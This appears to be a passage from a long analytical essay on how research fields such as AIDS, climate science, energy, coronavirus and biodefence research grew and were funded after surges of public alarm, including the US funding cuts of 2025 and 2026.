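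From the early 1990s, an informal rule reserved roughly a tenth of the NIH budget for AIDS research. The share was 9.8 percent in 1990 and 12 percent in 1998. Because of this rule, AIDS research gained a large sum when the NIH budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, and new alarm about AIDS did not cause the increase. The NIH dropped the rule in 2015. By 2024 the share had fallen to about 7 percent, although the dollar amount had not fallen.

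#### Researchers and patients

The field grew largely by attracting established scientists, and less by training new ones. Training received about 1 percent of the AIDS budget in 1990, compared with 4 percent of the NIH's other spending, and the Institute of Medicine wanted to triple it. The NIH defined AIDS research narrowly, so established scientists had to turn towards HIV to qualify for AIDS funding. Those who did had better odds, since in 1989 the NIH funded 34 percent of approved AIDS applications and 27 percent of others. This fits Myers's account of targeted grants.

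The number of AIDS research project grants rose from 182 in 1986 to 501 in 1988. That year, the institute with the largest AIDS budget received more than 400 unsolicited applications, up from 150, while applications responding to its own calls fell from 250 to 130. Scientists were proposing their own ideas about HIV, which is a better sign of a working field than the size of the budget, but these figures don't show how many of the applicants were still studying HIV ten years later.

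Patients and their friends also became part of the field. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how activists taught themselves virology and trial design until researchers had to take their arguments seriously. For example, they objected to trials that barred participants from taking drugs against the infections AIDS brings. Participants had a strong reason to break this rule secretly, which would spoil the results. Researchers came to accept several of the activists' points, and activists won seats on the Clinical Trials Group's committees.

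Treatment Action Group's *AIDS Research at the NIH* (1992) shows the extent of this expertise. In it, Gregg Gonsalves and Mark Harrington, who had been members of ACT UP, reviewed the NIH's whole $800 million AIDS programme for 1991, including 2,625 outside grants and contracts. They recommended changes, including a stronger Office of AIDS Research. Congress strengthened the office the following year. The field now had an outside group that read grant abstracts, knew the budget process and could keep working when reporters lost interest.

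The epidemic itself helped sustain all these arrangements. Deaths kept rising for eight years after coverage peaked, and more than a million Americans live with HIV today. Tens of thousands of people were dying each year in the early 1990s, so there would have been a large AIDS programme even without the spike in coverage, though perhaps it would have started later. AIDS shows that a field can keep its funding for decades after coverage fades if the danger stays visible and institutions exist to spend the money. But it is a single case, chosen because the field grew, so it cannot show that the institutions would have lasted if the danger had passed or remained hypothetical.

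### Whether the money went to the right research

The first AIDS grants were uneven in quality. NIH reviewers scored applications from 100 (best) to 500 (worst). In 1982 only one of the National Cancer Institute's 24 AIDS grants had a score worse than 250, but in 1983, as the programme expanded, 10 of 30 did. Scientists complained for years that weak AIDS projects were getting money. The loss of quality was temporary, as scores for AIDS and other research began to converge by 1988 and were comparable in 1989.

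Administrators were scarcer than money. In 1986 a staff of four managed $52.3 million of AIDS programmes at the NIH's infectious disease institute, or about $13 million each. Two years later 42 people managed $203.2 million, or under $5 million each. According to the Institute of Medicine, 80-hour weeks were typical and a third of the staff left each year. The NIH's own hospital opened a 26-bed AIDS unit but could at first staff only 14 beds. These shortages limited how much money the NIH could absorb, and the budget office's cap on staff made them worse.

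Haste also affected the kind of research the NIH funded. In 1986 it spent 53 percent of its AIDS money on contracts, in which the agency specifies the work, and 19 percent on research project grants, which received 56 percent of the money in the rest of the NIH. Contracts let the agency start large drug trials quickly, but left less money for scientists who wanted to study how the virus caused disease. In 1990 the Institute of Medicine thought vaccines, behavioural research and treatments for AIDS-related infections were also underfunded, and judged that most areas could productively use an immediate increase of up to 25 percent.

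#### The Levine report

In 1996 a committee led by Arnold Levine, a Princeton molecular biologist, published a fuller review. The Office of AIDS Research had commissioned it, and more than 100 scientists, doctors and activists took part. By then AIDS research cost about $1.4 billion a year. The committee found that the NIH gave too little money to projects that individual scientists had proposed, that its vaccine programme lacked leadership, and that its institutes coordinated their work poorly. It also objected that some projects charged to the AIDS budget had little to do with AIDS.

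That last complaint is about relabelling, which a budget reserved for one disease encourages. The institutes had also widened their definition of AIDS research to include closely related immunology and microbiology after Congress dropped the earmark for 1990. The Institute of Medicine had recommended this wider definition for the whole NIH because it thought the narrow one had served its purpose of drawing in established researchers. Basic research on the immune system may well have been the best way to understand HIV, but the wider definition makes the growth in spending after 1990 harder to interpret.

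The NIH acted on some of the criticism. It recruited the Nobel laureate David Baltimore to lead a committee on vaccine research, raised spending on vaccines and founded a Vaccine Research Center. By then, vaccines had received a small share of the AIDS budget for years. In 1990 they received about $80 million, around a tenth of the total, while treatments received nearly four times as much. This may have been because patients and their advocates needed drugs immediately, while the people a vaccine would protect did not yet know they were at risk. There is still no effective vaccine, and earlier spending might not have produced one because HIV mutates so quickly.

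#### Money and the burden of disease

Critics also complained that AIDS received too much research money for the number of people it killed. By 1990 federal spending on AIDS research was approaching that on cancer and heart disease, both of which killed many more Americans. The Institute of Medicine replied that AIDS killed mostly young people, was infectious and was still spreading. It preferred to count years of life lost before age 65. In 1987 AIDS accounted for 432,000 such years, heart disease for 1.5 million and cancer for 1.8 million. But the institute cited forecasts that the AIDS figure would reach 1.2 to 1.4 million by 1991.

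In 1991, NIH spent about $620 on AIDS for each year of life that forecasters expected to be lost to the disease. In 1990, the National Cancer Institute spent about $800 on work other than AIDS for each year of life lost to cancer in 1987. On this rough measure, AIDS research was not overfunded at the time. The measure leaves out deaths after 65, and counting them gives a very different answer because most cancer and heart patients are older than that.

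The complaint became stronger once treatment worked. In 1999, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared NIH funding for 29 conditions with their burden in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and AIDS was among those that received more than their burden predicted. Defenders of the budget could reply that research had helped reduce the burden, so cutting the budget in proportion would penalise success. Combination therapy accounts for much of the fall in deaths after 1995. Drug companies developed its key ingredients, the protease inhibitors, but the companies built on public research into the virus, and publicly funded trials helped establish how well the combinations worked.

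AIDS research also benefited other fields. Most of the scientists and doctors surveyed by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment believed it had already contributed substantially to virology, immunology and molecular biology. Immunologists learned about the normal immune system by studying CD4, a molecule HIV uses to enter cells. In 2020, two of the HIV trial networks turned to testing vaccines and treatments for COVID-19. Nobody has compared these benefits with what the same money would have achieved in, say, stroke research, so we can't tell from them whether the AIDS budget was the right size.

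### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the Trump administration has put these institutions under more strain than at any time since their founding. *The Future of the HIV Response* reports that the NIH terminated 191 HIV-specific grants in the first half of that year, cutting more than $200 million. In May officials told Duke University and Scripps, an independent institute in California, that the NIH would stop funding their vaccine programmes, which it first funded in 2012. According to Healthbeat's *Trump administration is ending multiple HIV vaccine studies, scientists and officials say* (2025), the stated reason was a decision to "go with currently available approaches to eliminate HIV". AVAC, an HIV prevention advocacy group, estimates that the programmes received about $67 million a year, a tenth of the world's spending on HIV vaccine research. The programmes' grants ran out in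 June 2026.

The total budget held up much better. HIVMA's *In a major victory, Congress maintains federal funding for HIV programs* reports that Congress kept HIV funding flat for 2026 and rejected nearly $2 billion in proposed cuts to care and workforce programmes. The NIH Office of AIDS Research's *FY 2027 NIH HIV/AIDS Professional Judgment Budget* puts an expansion of $1.059 billion at 32 percent of the 2026 level, which implies a 2026 budget of about $3.3 billion, the same as in 2024. An unchanged total is little help to a laboratory whose grant has ended, and inflation has reduced what the money buys.

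The NIH Office of AIDS Research, which has a basis in law, has also survived, and it still had its own chapter in the budget request that April (NIH Office of AIDS Research, 2026). In October it published a research plan up to 2030. Collins (2026), who writes for a treatment advocacy group, reads the plan in *New US HIV research plan* as a move away from basic and clinical science towards implementation research, the study of how to get existing treatments to more people. Collins also notes that the plan went through a year of review for agreement with the administration's priorities. Better use of existing drugs could save many lives, since a large share of Americans with HIV are not getting effective treatment. But a scientist who designs vaccines cannot easily switch to implementation research, so an office can keep its name and budget while part of the research capacity it once supported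 disappears.

The trial networks came closer to closing. Four of them share more than $300 million a year, and their current funding expires on 30 November 2027. The administration missed its own August 2026 date for inviting applications for the next seven years of funding. Positively Aware's *HIV advocates sound alarm as NIH hits 'pause'* reports that in October the NIH told the networks to pause new studies that had not enrolled anyone and could not finish before the funding expires. The seven-year cycle had protected the networks between renewals, but it also put all four at risk at once because their funding came up for renewal together.

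The NIH finally invited applications on 20 November. Treatment Action Group's *TAG Scores a Big Win in Our Fight to Save AIDS Research* (2026) attributes this to two years of work by activists, researchers and congressional staff. The group has an interest in claiming credit, and the administration had promised to publish the calls for applications anyway. Treatment Action Group's director is still Mark Harrington, who helped review the NIH's AIDS grants in 1992, so at least this part of the field's capacity has outlasted the publicity by more than thirty years. Applications for the new cycle are due on 9 March 2027, and the networks do not yet know how much money they will receive.

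## The history of climate science

Global warming reached American front pages in the summer of 1988. By then scientists had been measuring the rise in carbon dioxide for thirty years and modelling its effects for more than twenty, so they had far longer to prepare for their field's first big attention spike than AIDS researchers did.

### A field built before the alarm

In the middle of the twentieth century, the study of climate was a "scientific backwater", according to Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics, and most climatologists compiled weather statistics. The field then grew mainly on money that the government was spending for other reasons, not because of public concern about warming. The US Navy and other military services began paying for basic research after the Second World War, and many of the early papers in Weart's history acknowledge support from the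 Office of Naval Research.

In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began continuous measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Within a few years his measurements showed that the concentration was rising. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, who worked at a US government laboratory, used a simple model of the atmosphere to calculate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth's surface by about 2.3°C. A National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney then compared more detailed models from two groups, one led by Manabe and the other by James Hansen of NASA. The Charney report of 1979 estimated that a doubling would cause warming of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

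The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, still gave that range in 2013. The field had therefore reached one of its central results nine years before the public alarm. Decades of research on much larger budgets did little to narrow the range, but greatly strengthened the evidence that people were causing the warming.

### The summer of 1988

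In November 1987 Hansen told a Senate committee that greenhouse gases were warming the planet, and the press took little notice. When he returned to the committee on 23 June 1988, much of the United States was in severe drought and the temperature in Washington was close to 38°C. He testified that he was 99 percent confident that the recent warming was a real trend. The science had changed little in seven months, but the weather had made people much more willing to listen, and this time newspapers across the country put the story on their front pages.

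The 1988 alarm over global warming is more useful than most for separating the effects of media attention from the effects of events. Climate scientists soon traced that year's American drought mainly to unusual temperatures in the tropical Pacific, so coverage had jumped without a similar jump in the long-term danger. A proper natural experiment would also need a comparison country with a wet summer and little press coverage. Britain is a rough substitute, since it had no such drought. But Margaret Thatcher gave a speech on global warming that September, and the Met Office opened its Hadley Centre for climate research in 1990. Either the alarm had spread to Britain, or governments were ready to act on the science anyway.

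Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Global Change Research and NASA's Earth Observing System* (1993) describes its three working groups, which covered the science of climate change, its likely impacts and the possible responses. The groups published their first reports in 1990. The governing bodies of both UN organisations had already called for an intergovernmental assessment in 1987, so the idea predated the drought and Hansen's testimony. Public alarm probably made governments take the new panel more seriously.

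The US research programme also had earlier origins. The Committee on Earth Sciences, made up of officials from several federal agencies, had been working on a plan since 1987 and published its strategy, *Our Changing Planet*, in January 1989. *Our Changing Planet* mentions the 1988 drought and the past year's public attention to global warming, but it mainly argues that the science had matured, that satellites and supercomputers would soon make it possible to study the whole planet, and that the necessary organisations were "basically in place". The committee was asking for money and so had an interest in calling its field ready, but the work of Keeling, Manabe and Charney's panel suggests it was right. This is the situation Kingdon described, in which a proposal is already finished when a policy window opens.

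Congress took up the Global Change Research Act that month. The Senate passed it by 100 votes to none in February 1990, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in November. It gave the new US Global Change Research Program a legal basis and required an assessment of global change and its effects at least every four years. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* (2000) says it is hard to name a single event that led the government to start the program, and instead describes "a long succession of events".

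### How much of the money was new

Reported funding for the programme rose nearly eightfold between 1989 and the budget request for 1991. The years are fiscal years.

| Budget figure | $ million | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 funding | 133.9 | – |
| 1990, first request | 190.5 | Planned expansion |
| 1990, revised | 659.3 | NASA programmes moved in from another category |
| 1991 request | 1,034.1 | Mostly new money |
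| 1993 funding | about 1,300 | Further growth, mostly at NASA |

The largest percentage increase came mostly from relabelling. Officials divided federal research into "focused" programmes, which counted towards the total, and "contributing" programmes, which agencies had started for other reasons and which didn't count. The 1990 figure rose from $190.5 million to $659.3 million chiefly because several NASA programmes moved from "contributing" to "focused", according to the U.S. Global Change Research Program's plan for 1991.

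Even the first budget request after the summer of 1988 consisted mostly of existing work. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put the share at about 70 percent, which matches the $133.9 million that agencies were already spending. The request therefore included about $57 million in new money.

By contrast, the extra $375 million requested for 1991 was new money, according to Robert Corell, a senior committee official cited in Pennisi's *Billion-Dollar Budget For Global Change Means Big Boosts For NASA, NOAA, NSF*. The budget tables support his claim. Focused and contributing programmes together cost $1,513 million in 1990 and would cost $1,952 million under the 1991 request, an increase of 29 percent. Moving programmes between the two categories cannot change this total, although agencies could still have added old work previously counted in neither. Congress approved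 most of the increase.

On these figures, a little under half of the $900 million rise between 1989 and the 1991 request was new money. That is still a large increase for a field in two years, but the published totals make it look about twice as large as it was.

#### Satellites and smaller projects

NASA accounted for 74 percent of the revised 1990 budget and 64 percent of the 1991 request. Much of its share was for the Earth Observing System, a series of satellites it had been planning since the early 1980s. An agency that has already designed a large project can spend new money much faster than a university department that first has to hire people.

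The Office of Technology Assessment found that this skewed the programme. Congress usually changed each agency's budget by a small percentage, so it was easier to add money at NASA, which had $921 million for global change research in 1993, than at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had $67 million. In one budget round, NASA received more than it had requested for a group of international ocean projects, while its partners NOAA and the National Science Foundation received nothing for them. Scientists at a 1993 workshop said fairly cheap measurements from aircraft and ground stations lacked funding, although researchers needed them to check the satellite data.

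Little of the new money was specifically for training. Pennisi reports $15 million for training in 1991, about 1.5 percent of the request and close to the share in the AIDS budget at the time. Research grants also pay for doctoral students, so the programme trained more people than the training money alone paid for. But much of a budget increase can go to satellites, which add few people who can supervise the next generation.

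One arrangement helped the money last. For the first three years, agencies agreed not to move their global change funds to other purposes, even to make up for unexpected cuts, and in return the White House budget office committed to an overall level of funding for five years. The arrangement ended in 1993.

### Media coverage and the growth of research

American newspaper coverage of global warming peaked around 1990 and then fell for several years. It rose to a much higher peak in 2007, after Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* and during the release of a new IPCC assessment. It peaked again at the end of 2009, with the Copenhagen climate summit and the publication of emails stolen from climate scientists. Coverage then dropped sharply.

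The US climate science programme's budget peaked in 1995 after inflation, about five years after the first peak in media coverage, according to *President's FY 2009 climate science budget proposal remains below the 2001 level*, by the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower advocacy group. The request for 2009 was 18 percent below the 1995 level, even though the programme had absorbed more existing NASA work in 2007. It was 7 percent above the previous year's budget and came soon after the 2007 peak in coverage. Most of the increase was for satellite equipment, including two new missions that the National Academy of Sciences had listed as top priorities, so the money again went to a plan that had already been prepared.

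Counts of papers grew much more steadily. Haunschild, Bornmann and Marx (2016), in *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics*, searched a large database of journals and found 222,060 papers on climate change from 1980 to 2014. The number published each year rose tenfold between 1991 and 2010, while the number of papers of all kinds in the database only doubled. Growth by a factor of ten in 19 years means a doubling time of

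19 × log 2 / log 10 ≈ 5.7 years,

or growth of about 13 percent a year. This growth continued through the quiet years of the 1990s, when there was much less media coverage to attract people to the field. It also continued while the US programme's budget was shrinking, partly because the papers came from many countries and much of the American budget was for satellites.

These figures cannot show whether the 1988 spike made the field grow faster. The chart shows a large jump in papers between 1990 and 1991, when the first effects of new funding might appear, but the database only began to include abstracts in 1991. A search that covers abstracts finds far more papers, sometimes ten times as many. Haunschild and colleagues therefore warn that the jump is not a real increase in output.

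An earlier study, *The growth of climate change science* (Stanhill, 2001), found that the literature grew by about 6.5 percent a year between 1951 and 1997, doubling every 11 years. The later rate of 13 percent is twice as high, but the difference may reflect how papers were counted rather than the "faster growth" pattern described earlier, with the rate rising after 1988. Stanhill counted abstracts in a single journal of the American Meteorological Society, while Haunschild and colleagues searched thousands of journals in many fields, so the two rates could differ even if the growth of the field never changed. Stanhill also stressed that factors outside science influence the growth of climate research, and offered two very different interpretations of the same curve.

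Relabelling may also have inflated the later count. Haunschild and colleagues note that researchers in neighbouring disciplines have tended to relate their work to climate even when it is mainly about something else. The largest group of papers in their data, about 29 percent of those published up to 2012, concerns plants, soils, forests, farming and similar subjects. Ecologists would have written some of these papers anyway, perhaps with a different title.

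A better test would count papers by their titles alone, in the same journals, from about 1975 to 2000, and compare them with papers in another earth science that had no burst of publicity. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret, because newcomers take years to train, so a real effect would be spread over many years and look like steady growth.

Attention in 1988 therefore probably sped up the building of institutions around a field that was ready for them. The US plan was in preparation by 1987, and within four years it was backed by a law and several hundred million dollars a year of new money. Without the spike, Congress might have passed a similar law after the IPCC's first reports in 1990 or the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, in which case the spike brought the programme forward by only a few years. Or the programme might have stayed near its first request of $190.5 million, in which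 case the spike made a very large difference. We can't tell from the budget figures or the paper counts which would have happened.

### What the new money studied

The US programme set out to observe, understand and predict changes in the Earth's environment. It deliberately left out research on mitigation (reducing greenhouse gas emissions) and adaptation (coping with warming). According to the Office of Technology Assessment, officials wanted to keep the programme focused on science and clearly separate from policymaking. They gave mitigation and adaptation to another working group, which had no control over budgets, did little more than list existing projects, and had disappeared by 1992. Research on "human interactions", the part of the programme closest to social science, received $4.8 million in 1990, or 0.7 percent of the budget.

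The same gap appears in the paper counts. Haunschild and colleagues describe research on adaptation, mitigation and vulnerability as next to insignificant until 2004 and growing quickly after that. Papers on adaptation or mitigation were about 4 percent of the climate papers published from 1980 to 2012.

In *The misallocation of climate research funding*, Overland and Sovacool argue that funders neglected the most urgent question, how to get societies to cut emissions. They examined 4.3 million research grants worth $1.3 trillion from 333 funders in 37 countries. They searched the grants' titles and summaries for climate terms, once with a list of 9 terms and once with a list of 89, and averaged the results. From 1990 to 2018, the natural and technical sciences received about $40 billion for climate research, while the social sciences and humanities received $4.6 billion.

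Overland and Sovacool then read a random sample of 1,500 social science grants to see which ones concerned mitigation. They report that the social science of mitigation received $393 million, or 5.21 percent of climate research funding and 0.12 percent of all research funding. The dollar figure is inconsistent with these percentages, since $393 million is less than 1 percent of the $44.6 billion total. The percentages are consistent with each other if climate research received 2.38 percent of all funding, their lower estimate, but they then imply about $1.6 billion for the social science of mitigation. The $393 million may be the total for the sample alone. The share is small either way, but the often quoted dollar figure is unreliable.

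Social science's small share of funding does not by itself prove misallocation, because satellites and ocean measurements cost far more than surveys and a sensible funder might spend more on them. Overland and Sovacool reply that the average social science grant in their data was slightly larger than the average natural science grant. But they include only competitive grants, so the comparison leaves out satellite programmes that agencies run themselves. They also do not measure how much another million dollars would achieve in each field, which matters most for judging the allocation. They admit that some social science on energy is weak, citing an earlier review in which 29 percent of 4,444 studies had no research design. A sudden large increase in funding might have paid for more work of that kind. They declare that, as social scientists, they have an interest in the outcome.

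Sovacool, Daniels and AbdulRafiu (2022), in *Science for whom?*, acknowledge contrary evidence from Callaghan and colleagues, whose study of more than 400,000 papers found that social science is over-represented in IPCC reports, while agriculture and engineering are under-represented. This weakens the claim that policymakers hear too little from social scientists, but it concerns the use of published papers, not how funders divided the money.

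Sovacool and colleagues also assembled a new sample of 1,000 publicly funded projects worth $2.268 billion. Adaptation received the most money. Industrial decarbonisation received 11 percent, about a third as much, according to the University of Sussex's *The Dynamics of Global Public Research Funding on Climate Change, Energy, Transport* (2023). The sample is only illustrative, as Sovacool and colleagues acknowledge. They started with 114,201 possible projects and lost most of them to duplicate entries, missing details and dead email addresses. Of the 1,500 project leaders they selected, about 5 percent could not recall the project or had led it only in name. One had "no idea how much money came to us". If funders and scientists keep such poor records, any precise estimate of how well the money was targeted deserves some suspicion.

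The early focus on physical science was reasonable in 1989, when scientists still disagreed about how much of the warming people had caused. It became harder to defend after the IPCC concluded in 1995 that there was a discernible human influence on climate. Funding for other questions was slow to follow, which fits the earlier worry that institutions founded during an alarm may keep working on the questions of that time. The US programme widened its scope from the mid-1990s, but NASA's satellites still made up more than half of its budget request for 2001, at $923 million compared with $843 million for all other research and surface measurements, according to the Clinton White House.

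### From a unanimous vote to a partisan issue

Climate research had support from both parties when the programme began. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist writing for the American think tank AEI, recalls that a Democratic Congress passed the 1990 Act unanimously and a Republican president signed it. In opinion polls in the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were still about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun, but by 2008 the gap was more than 30 percentage points.

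Attention contributed to this change because, once the public saw global warming as a major problem, governments began to discuss limits on emissions, which threatened coal, oil and car companies. In 1989, the year after Hansen's testimony, some of these companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that campaigned against emission limits and publicly questioned the science behind them. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to cut emissions, gave politicians in both parties a specific policy to support or oppose, and many voters followed their party. Public interest had helped the research programme through Congress, but it also gave opponents of emission limits a reason to attack the field.

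A field can also gain funding because politicians who oppose a policy would rather pay for more research than act. According to the Government Accountability Project, President George W. Bush argued that scientists should resolve the remaining uncertainties before the government required emission cuts. However, the programme's budget was lower in real terms for almost all of his presidency than in 2001.

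For a long time polarisation did more damage to climate policy than to climate research. According to the American Institute of Physics, Republicans fought to delay and weaken regulations, but essential government funding for research continued. Scientists still faced political and personal attacks, and the field became an easier target in budget disputes. In the debate over the 2012 budget, a few Republicans proposed cutting NASA's earth science to protect human space flight. A commentator at CNAS, a Washington think tank, called climate change "a convenient excuse", noting that at least two of those who favoured space flight came from Florida and Texas.

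It is hard to say how much publicity contributed to the polarisation. Emission limits would have threatened the same companies even if the issue had reached the public slowly, and American politics became more partisan on many subjects over these decades. The reader who raised global warming as a warning to AI safety advocates in 2023 had a plausible case, but the climate example is not evidence that less coverage would have prevented the split. It does show that early support from both parties can disappear once a field's findings imply costly rules.

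### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has gone much further than earlier opponents of climate research. In April 2025 it ended funding for the coordinating staff of the US Global Change Research Program and dismissed the scientists writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, the report the 1990 Act requires. On 30 June it took down the website that held the previous five. A separate group later set up climate.us, a site outside the government.

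The administration's 2026 budget also proposed closing NOAA's research office. Congress rejected this and kept most climate research funding, much as it did for HIV. But in December 2025 the White House announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, a leading centre for climate modelling since the 1960s. The White House budget director called the centre a source of "climate alarmism". In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC. The panel can continue without the United States, but it loses the support of the country that has produced the most climate papers.

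Polarisation was clearly one reason for these decisions, given how officials explained them. It cannot be the only reason for the wider cuts to science, since the administration ended HIV vaccine programmes in the same period, even though both parties had supported HIV research for decades.

The law behind the US programme did not protect its staff or its main report, the national assessment, although it may still help to restore them. Governments have often been late with the assessment, producing only five between 1990 and 2023 instead of the eight or so the law required. In 2007, after environmental groups sued, a federal judge ordered the Bush administration to produce an overdue one. Outsiders can use the law to demand that the work resume, but a court order cannot quickly replace the scientists and staff who have left.

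## Comparing other fields that grew after an alarm

AIDS research and climate science each gained a law, a central office and decades of funding after a burst of publicity. On their own, these two cases are weak evidence that alarms build lasting fields or that laws and offices sustain them, because people chose to study these fields after they had grown. Far fewer people write the history of alarms that had little lasting effect.

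An invented example shows how much this selection bias can mislead. Suppose governments set up a special office after 80 of 100 alarms, and a fifth of the fields last whether or not they have one. Of the 20 fields that last, 16 will have an office. Someone who studied only those 20 would probably credit the offices, although 64 other fields had an office and still faded. A fair comparison therefore needs to include fields that shrank as well as fields that grew.

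### Energy research after the 1973 oil shock

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and the world price roughly quadrupled within months. Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency the following year. Bloomberg's *Nuclear Is Out, Hydrogen Is In* (2023) reports that public energy research budgets in the agency's member countries doubled between 1974 and 1980, then fell steadily for more than a decade as oil became cheap.

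The fall was especially steep in the United States. Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* puts the federal budget for energy technology at about $9.9 billion in 1978 and $1.9 billion in 1998, both in 2020 dollars. The budget was close to its peak five years after the 1973 embargo, had roughly halved after ten years, and had fallen by about four fifths by 1998. Unless it had grown about fivefold between 1973 and 1978, it was lower in 1998 than in 1973.

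New institutions did not prevent this. The government set up two energy agencies in 1974 and 1975 and merged them into the Department of Energy in 1977. The department still exists, but after spending about equally on energy and defence until 1981, it built up its work on nuclear weapons, according to the American Physical Society's *R&D Priorities Within the Department of Energy*. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support fuel made from coal and shale, and abolished it six years later. A solar research institute in Colorado lost much of its staff in the early 1980s but became a national laboratory in 1991.

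Cheap oil only partly explains the cuts to federal energy research. The Reagan administration began cutting in 1981, when oil was still expensive, because it thought companies should pay for applied research. The 1986 collapse in oil prices then removed most of the pressure to restore the money. PNNL, a US government laboratory, reported that federal energy research fell by 22 percent after inflation during the 1990s, the largest cut in any area, while health research grew by 21 percent. AIDS and cancer together accounted for nearly 30 percent of the health total.

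A second surge came in the late 2000s, helped by the 2009 economic stimulus. Energy Connects' *What Peaks and Dips in US Funding of Energy R&D Mean* notes that it did not last either, even though oil regularly cost more than $100 a barrel. But budgets did not fall all the way back. According to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* (2020), member countries spent a third more in 2019 than in 2008, though much less than at the 2009 peak. Concern about climate change could explain that increase. Public spending is now about 0.04 percent of GDP, less than half the 1980 share, according to EUCI's *Clean energy startup investments totaling 230 billion over the last decade*. EERA, a European alliance of energy research bodies, reports that the global total fell again in 2024.

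The first surge had a more lasting effect on what the United States studied. Before 1973, federal energy research concentrated on nuclear power and fossil fuels. The crises of the 1970s added renewable energy and efficiency. Renewables received about 18 percent of federal energy research money between 1978 and 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History*. Solar research continued to receive funding even though the overall budget shrank.

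### Coronavirus research after SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) emerged in southern China in late 2002. It infected about 8,000 people, killed 774 of them and stopped spreading in 2004. The virus was a coronavirus, from a family that most doctors associated with the common cold.

Before the SARS outbreak, researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year with coronaviruses in the title. In *Coronavirus*, Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues (2020) counted 290 such papers in 2003 and 679 in 2004, then a sharp fall in 2005. A related disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), appeared in 2012 and started a smaller rise, to a peak of 340 papers in 2016. By 2018 the number had fallen to 273.

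Grants rose and fell later than papers. The NIH funded 28 coronavirus grants in 2002 and 103 in 2008, after which the number fell steeply, according to Undark's *For Experts Who Study Coronaviruses, a Grim Vindication* (2020). Doctors could publish descriptions of their patients within weeks, whereas a laboratory project usually runs for several years. A count of grants five years after the outbreak would therefore have shown the field at its largest. The drop came long after the news coverage had stopped, when the first large set of grants would have been ending. The stock-and-flow model predicts this timing for temporary posts.

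#### Who left and who stayed

The virologist Susan Weiss told Undark that scientists "rush in and they rush out." Jairam Lingappa, an epidemiologist who had worked on SARS at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, moved to HIV. In Quartz's *How US science funding could have prepared us for Covid-19*, he says that the new job suited his interests, but that he probably moved mainly because SARS was fading as a threat and he expected its funding to run out. Stanley Perlman of the University of Iowa had taught many young scientists, but most of them did not go into coronavirus research, according to KFF Health News' *Before Outbreak, Not A Lot Of Scientists Were Studying Coronaviruses* (2020).

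Publication records fit these accounts. *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* (Kagan, Moran-Gilad and Fire, 2020) compared research on nine viral diseases. The typical SARS author had been publishing for four years, compared with seven for the typical HIV author. Among authors with more than one paper on a disease, SARS researchers averaged 3.84 papers on it and HIV researchers averaged 6.31. HIV researchers had steady funding throughout the period, so the gap reflects opportunity as well as commitment.

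Scientists in large collaborations fared better. Ralph Baric and Mark Denison kept their shared funding and later tested remdesivir, which became an early treatment for COVID-19. Brenda Hogue, who ran a smaller laboratory in Arizona, had to set aside a SARS vaccine project when her funding fell in 2008.

#### The vaccine nobody would test

Peter Hotez's group in Texas got further with another vaccine. It developed the vaccine with NIH money, found that it protected laboratory animals, and manufactured it. Hotez (2020) told Congress in *Beyond Coronaviruses* that by then nobody was catching SARS, and neither governments nor companies would pay for clinical trials. He thought a few million dollars for trials and a stockpile might have saved the world economy tens of billions. But he was seeking money for his own programme, and nobody knew whether a vaccine against the first SARS virus would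 work against the second. The group's expertise was still useful in designing Corbevax, a COVID-19 vaccine that India authorised in December 2021.

Coronavirus research also stayed above its pre-SARS level. Coronavirus papers made up 0.77 of every 10,000 scientific articles before 2003, 8.41 in 2004 and 2.46 in 2016, although MERS accounts for much of the 2016 figure. According to Quartz, the NIH's infectious disease institute had planned to spend at most $5 million a year on coronaviruses before raising the figure to $51 million. *Blind Spot*, a report by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts $685 million of NIH coronavirus projects from 2003 to early 2020, or about $40 million a year. The two sources define coronavirus research differently, but the gap between $5 million and $40 million is too large for definitions alone to explain. Still, before COVID-19, companies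 had no coronavirus products on the market and were running only six trials, all at the earliest stage.

Other counts suggest that coronavirus research held up better in the 2010s. *Collaboration Network and Trends of Global Coronavirus Disease Research* finds that output peaked in 2005, declined, and then stayed stable from 2010 to 2019. *One-year in* describes a community of 22,000 researchers whose output doubled between 2008 and 2018, in line with biology as a whole. Some of these researchers study a pig coronavirus, and because it causes losses for farmers, that work has a source of support that doesn't depend on human outbreaks.

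The same cycle followed COVID-19. *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development* (Fleming, Smith and colleagues, 2026) traces $6.7 billion in public and charitable grants for coronavirus vaccines. About half went to grants that began in 2020, and only $35 million to grants that began in 2025. New US awards fell to about $6 million in 2025, with none of it for vaccines that would protect against several coronaviruses at once. The figures leave out companies and assign each award to its first year, so laboratories' actual spending fell less abruptly than the grant totals.

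### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, far fewer than SARS did. NIH spending on biodefence nevertheless rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. It was about $1.7 billion in 2006 and still near that level in 2011, although inflation had reduced its value.

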